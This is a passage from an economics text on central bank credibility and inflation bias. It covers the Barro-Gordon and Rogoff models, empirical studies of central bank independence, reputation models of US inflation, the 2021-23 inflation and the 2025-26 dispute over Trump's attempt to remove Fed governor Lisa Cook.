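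The example above shows how much a government could gain by going back on delegation. Under Walsh's contract, people expect zero inflation on average. If the government waived the fine after wages were settled, it could have one point more inflation and reduce society's loss by 2, whatever the shock. With a central banker who gives inflation double weight, overruling her would reduce the loss by only 0.5 in an ordinary year, but by 4.5 in a year when a shock has cut output by 6 points. Delegation therefore works only if the government would lose more than it gains by overruling the central bank, and the pressure to overrule it is greatest in a recession.

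The objection is correct, but delegation can still help. Changing a law takes longer than changing an interest rate, and it happens in public. If the government needs two years to take back control and most wage agreements last one year, wage setters can account for the change in their next agreement, so the government can no longer surprise them. Kydland and Prescott had proposed a two-year delay for similar reasons. Delegation is weaker if the government can get the policy it wants without changing the law, for example by threatening individual officials.

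The other belief McCallum called a fallacy was that a central bank without a binding rule must produce too much inflation. He argued that the bank can see that trying to exploit people's expectations leaves everybody worse off, so it can simply stop trying. In the single-sale example, this is like expecting the seller to work hard after the buyer has paid. She may do so, but McCallum's argument doesn't show why it would be in her interest.

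### Central bankers who do not feel the temptation

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who was vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) from 1994 to 1996, made a related objection in his book *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998). He reported that he had never seen colleagues tempted to surprise the public with inflation. They aimed for the normal rate of unemployment, not a lower one. Without the lower target, the inflation bias disappears, so in his view academic economists had spent years solving a problem that central banks did not have.

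One reply is that Barro and Gordon's central banker would not notice the temptation either. Once people expect high inflation, she sees only that lower inflation would cause a recession. Officials in the 1970s often gave this reason for tolerating inflation. Blinder's testimony is stronger evidence against the model for the 1990s, when expected inflation was already low and officials still did not try to exploit it.

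Alex Cukierman answered that a bias can arise even if the central banker aims for normal unemployment, provided that she minds unemployment above that rate more than unemployment below it. Suppose that she minimises the square of inflation plus the square of any unemployment above normal, and that a point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by a point. She must act before she knows whether a shock will put unemployment one point above normal or one point below, which are equally likely. She therefore adds a little inflation as insurance against high unemployment, and people come to expect inflation of 0.5 percent. If the shocks are twice as large, people expect 1 percent.

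It is also possible that politicians are the ones tempted and that central bankers feel the temptation only as political pressure. If so, Blinder's account is evidence that independence works, since he served at an independent central bank.

His own later research found more support for reputation than for contracts. In a survey he published in 2000, officials at 84 central banks rated a record of keeping one's word as the best way to become credible. They had little faith in arrangements that would penalize central bankers personally for inflation.

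### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

The best-known test is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, using the average of two indices that scored central banks on factors such as who appoints their boards. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, had inflation of about 3 percent a year. New Zealand and Spain, with some of the least independent, had about 8 percent. The countries with independent central banks also had steadier inflation.

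Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment, or to how much they varied. This fits poorly with Rogoff's theory, which implies that low inflation comes with larger swings in output. The shocks may have been too small for the larger swings to show, or independent central banks may have caused fewer disturbances themselves. Independence also may not have caused the low inflation.

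Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that central bank independence and low inflation have a common cause. Banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and where they are politically strong they obtain both. He also studied how much output 17 rich countries lost when they brought inflation down. If independence made promises of low inflation believable, countries with independent central banks should have lost less output than the others, but they did not.

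The correlation itself has proved sensitive to the sample and the method. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared 62 countries in 1997 and found that independence mattered little once they allowed for such things as openness to trade and political stability. In poorer countries the law is often a bad guide to practice. Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence was unrelated to inflation there, while countries that frequently replaced their governors had high inflation. (Governments may also dismiss governors because inflation is high.)

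Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010 and concluded that journals had favoured results supporting independence, but that a genuine effect remained after correcting for this. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez reported in 2020, using newer data, that legal independence also went with lower inflation in 118 developing countries. The link is probably real, but smaller and less certain than it looked in 1993.

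### Trade and unemployment as tests of the theory

In *Openness and Inflation* (1993), David Romer argued that central banks in open economies should be less tempted to create surprise inflation, because it lowers the value of the currency and makes imports more expensive, which does more harm in a country that imports a lot. Across 114 countries after 1973, inflation was lower where imports were a larger share of output. An import share 10 percentage points higher was associated with inflation roughly a tenth lower. There was almost no such pattern among the richest countries, and Romer took this as a sign that they had found other ways to overcome the commitment problem.

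Cristina Terra argued in 1998 that the result came mainly from heavily indebted countries during the debt crisis of the 1980s, which Romer disputed. Michael Bleaney found that the pattern had disappeared in the 1990s. Romer's explanation also implies that a given amount of surprise inflation should raise output less in open economies, but Jonathan Temple found little evidence of this in 2002. The theory is only one of several explanations for the earlier correlation.

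Peter Ireland tested a version of Barro and Gordon's model on quarterly US data from 1960 to 1997 in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation in the United States?* (1999). In the model, higher normal unemployment strengthens the temptation to inflate and so raises the discretionary inflation rate. Inflation should therefore follow normal unemployment as it drifts up and down over decades. The data fit this prediction, since both rose until around 1980 and then fell. The model failed a stricter test, however, because it could not account for how the two moved from quarter to quarter.

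Two series that each rise once and fall once are weak evidence, because many theories would predict the same pattern. Francisco Ruge-Murcia re-examined the data in 2003 and found that they better fit the kind of central bank Cukierman had described, which aims for normal unemployment but fears exceeding it more than falling below it. If he is right, there can be an inflation bias even though central bankers aim for normal unemployment, as Blinder said they do.

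### Central bankers in the laboratory

In 2003, Jasmina Arifovic and Thomas Sargent ran an experiment to test whether participants acting as central bankers would resist the temptation to create surprise inflation. In each group, one participant set inflation, apart from a random error, and several others tried to forecast it. Most groups did better than the theory of discretion predicts and came close to the outcome under commitment, although some central bankers later returned towards higher inflation.

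In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) compared groups whose central banker had to commit in advance with groups that played repeatedly without commitment. In their experiment, reputation was a poor substitute for commitment.

They then tested several remedies that real central banks use. The central banker could announce her plans without being bound by them, which economists call cheap talk. In other treatments, forecasters received more information about policy or the economy, or a committee made the decisions. These changes had only small or passing effects on welfare. Surprisingly, central bankers who had to commit in advance also steadied the economy better after shocks, so Rogoff's trade-off between low inflation and stable output did not appear.

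The experiment is evidence against the idea that repetition is enough. It is weaker evidence on whether real central bankers could do better, because they serve for years and care how colleagues and historians will judge them, so they have much more to lose than a participant who leaves after two hours with some cash.

### Fitting America's great inflation

US inflation was low in the early 1960s, rose through the 1970s and fell abruptly after Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Fed in 1979, raised interest rates. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* introduces Sargent's explanation, which is that policymakers thought they could lower unemployment by allowing higher inflation, then learned from the data of the 1970s that they could not.

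King and Lu (2021), in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*, explained the same episode by the public's beliefs about policymakers. As in Barro's model, people cannot see whether the policymaker can commit. But a policymaker who can commit can replace one who cannot, or the reverse, and policymakers only partly control inflation, so people learn gradually which kind is in office.

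Suppose that a committed policymaker aims for 2 percent inflation and an opportunist for 6, and that actual inflation typically misses the aim by 2 points. If people think there is a 0.5 probability that the policymaker is committed, which is the policymaker's reputation, they expect 4 percent inflation. If inflation turns out to be 5 percent, Bayes' rule lowers the reputation to 0.27, and people expect 4.9 percent the next year. A year at 2 percent would then raise the reputation to 0.73 and lower expected inflation to 3.1 percent. In the full model, the opportunist's aim varies, and the opportunist chooses higher inflation when people expect more.

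King and Lu estimated reputation from the predictions of professional forecasters, not from inflation itself, and then calculated how much inflation each type of policymaker would have chosen. In a later version of the paper, they report that between 1969 and 2005 actual inflation followed the choices of a policymaker without commitment until 1981 and those of a committed one afterwards.

This is the most direct empirical test of Barro's idea. It also accounts for why forecasters predicted too little inflation for much of the 1970s and too much in the 1980s. Such errors can be rational if people need time to recognise a new type of policymaker. But forecasters also look at recent inflation, so a measure built from their predictions will follow inflation to some extent under any theory. The model also does not explain why the Fed became able to commit in 1981. The law governing the Fed had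 hardly changed, but it had a new chairman, Paul Volcker, and it would be just as natural to call him a conservative central banker of Rogoff's kind.

King and Lu (2025), in the latest version of *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, study policymakers who take into account how their choices affect what people learn. Kostadinov and Roldán (2024), in *Reputation and the Credibility of Inflation Plans*, use a related model to ask how ambitious an inflation target should be. An ambitious target is more tempting to break, so a government that cannot commit loses its reputation faster. If an opportunist in the example above delivers 6 percent inflation, her reputation falls from 0.5 to 0.12 if the target was 2 percent, but only to 0.38 if it was 4 percent. Kostadinov and Roldán find that a government does best to announce a gradual decline in inflation, even if almost nobody initially believes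 it is committed.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Consumer prices in the United States rose by 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, the most in four decades. The Fed had kept its interest rate near zero until March of that year, when inflation was already close to 8 percent. It then raised the rate by more than 5 percentage points in 16 months, and by June 2023 inflation was down to 3 percent. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent throughout that year, whereas Volcker's disinflation had pushed it above 10 percent.

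Long-run inflation expectations barely moved. In the University of Michigan's survey, households expected inflation of about 3 percent a year over the next five to ten years, both when inflation peaked and after it had slowed. In early 1980 they had expected nearly 10 percent. Professional forecasts of inflation over the next ten years rose by about half a percentage point and then came down.

Gagnon and Rose, in *Why did inflation rise and fall so rapidly?*, say inflation surged because of pandemic disruptions, the rise in commodity prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and strong monetary and fiscal support that kept labour markets tight. They attribute its rapid fall partly to the credibility of the Fed's commitment to low inflation.

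The episode is hard to reconcile with models in which one bad period destroys trust, such as Barro's or the trigger-strategy model he developed with Gordon. It fits models in which people see only a noisy signal. If a committed central bank and an opportunistic one would both have allowed high inflation after shocks of this size, then high inflation gave people no evidence about which one they faced and no reason to change their minds.

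The calm does not prove that people trusted the Fed, though. Many households pay little attention to monetary policy. In past attempts to reduce inflation, professional forecasts hardly changed when the press reported that the Fed was more determined, and in the recent episode market measures of expected inflation did not fall on the days with the strongest reports. Reputation could explain the quick recovery, but so could temporary shocks, because inflation would have fallen even without credibility once supply chains recovered and commodity prices stopped rising.

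### Was the temptation unusually weak?

Four decades after his first proposal, Rogoff and three co-authors ask whether central banks ever solved the commitment problem, or merely faced little pressure towards inflation in the decades before the pandemic (Yared, Afrouzi and colleagues, 2024, *Changing Central Bank Pressures and Inflation*).

In Barro and Gordon's model, inflation under discretion is b/a, where b is the benefit of surprise inflation. Suppose that a = 1 and that freer trade and more competitive markets bring output closer to its best level, reducing b from 4 to 2. Inflation then falls from 4 to 2 percent, although the central bank is no more committed than before. It would rise again if trade became less free. Afrouzi and colleagues develop this idea in the standard model that central banks now use, in which firms have some market power and cannot change their prices at will.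 They expect global trends will "more likely than not" increase the pressure to inflate.

Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman of the Fed, welcomed the warning but doubted the mechanism. In his *Comments on* the paper (Kohn 2024), he found it hard to relate the model to how policymakers decide, since its results depend on how monopoly power and sticky prices distort the economy. This resembles Blinder's objection, and one can again reply that politicians may respond to those distortions even if central bankers do not.

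The argument weakens the evidence from low inflation before 2020, because central banks could have delivered it without commitment. But the argument is about averages over decades, so two years of high inflation cannot confirm it.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

The United States since 2025 is an unusually clear case of a government pressing an independent central bank. In August 2025 President Donald Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. No president had tried to remove a governor before in the Fed's 113 years, according to *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026). Trump was also urging Jerome Powell, then the chairman, to cut interest rates. He chose his adviser Stephen Miran to fill a vacancy on the board, and Miran planned to keep his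 White House job (*Fed nominee Miran tells senators he'll be independent of Trump*, Roll Call, 2025).

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. It made an exception for the Fed and let Fed governor Cook stay in office while her case continues (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The vote in her favour was 5 to 4 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook*).

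The court did not decide what counts as sufficient cause to dismiss a governor, and it left Trump free to try again if he gave Cook notice and a chance to respond. In October Trump set up a committee of three of his own officials and appointees to hear the allegations. Cook refused in November to appear before it. Her lawyer called it "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee has scheduled its hearing for 14 December, as EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026) reported.

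Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose to succeed Powell, told senators in April that he had never promised to cut interest rates, according to PBS News' *Kevin Warsh testifies in Senate Banking confirmation hearing for Fed chair* (2026). In September, under Warsh, the Fed raised its rate against the president's wishes. Prices rose by 0.4 percent in October, or about 5 percent at an annual rate. CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* reports that this strengthened expectations of another rate increase in December. Monthly figures are erratic, however. *Price pressures persisted in October* (Brown, 2026) reports that prices rose by nearly 0.9 percent in March and fell by 0.4 percent in June.

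The rate rise shows that appointing the chairman was not enough to get lower rates, but it is little evidence of whether Warsh is a committed central banker. In Barro's model an opportunist behaves well early in a long term, and in Vickers's a tough policymaker has a special reason to be strict at the start. Warsh also has only one of the 12 votes on the committee that sets rates, so the rise may reflect the other members' views.

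The dispute supports McCallum's view of delegation. The Fed's independence is only as strong as the obstacles to overruling it, and those now depend on how courts read "for cause". A dismissal would directly change one vote, but its effect on the remaining governors could be larger, because each would know that she might lose her job for resisting the president.

If the pressure worked, history suggests it would raise prices strongly and for a long time without raising output. Thomas Drechsel estimated these effects in *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), using records of meetings between presidents and Fed officials and Richard Nixon's well-documented pressure on the chairman Arthur Burns. The results match what Barro and Gordon's model predicts once people see through the attempt to raise output. The estimate depends heavily on Nixon's case, from a time when the Fed had much less of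 a record to protect than it has now.
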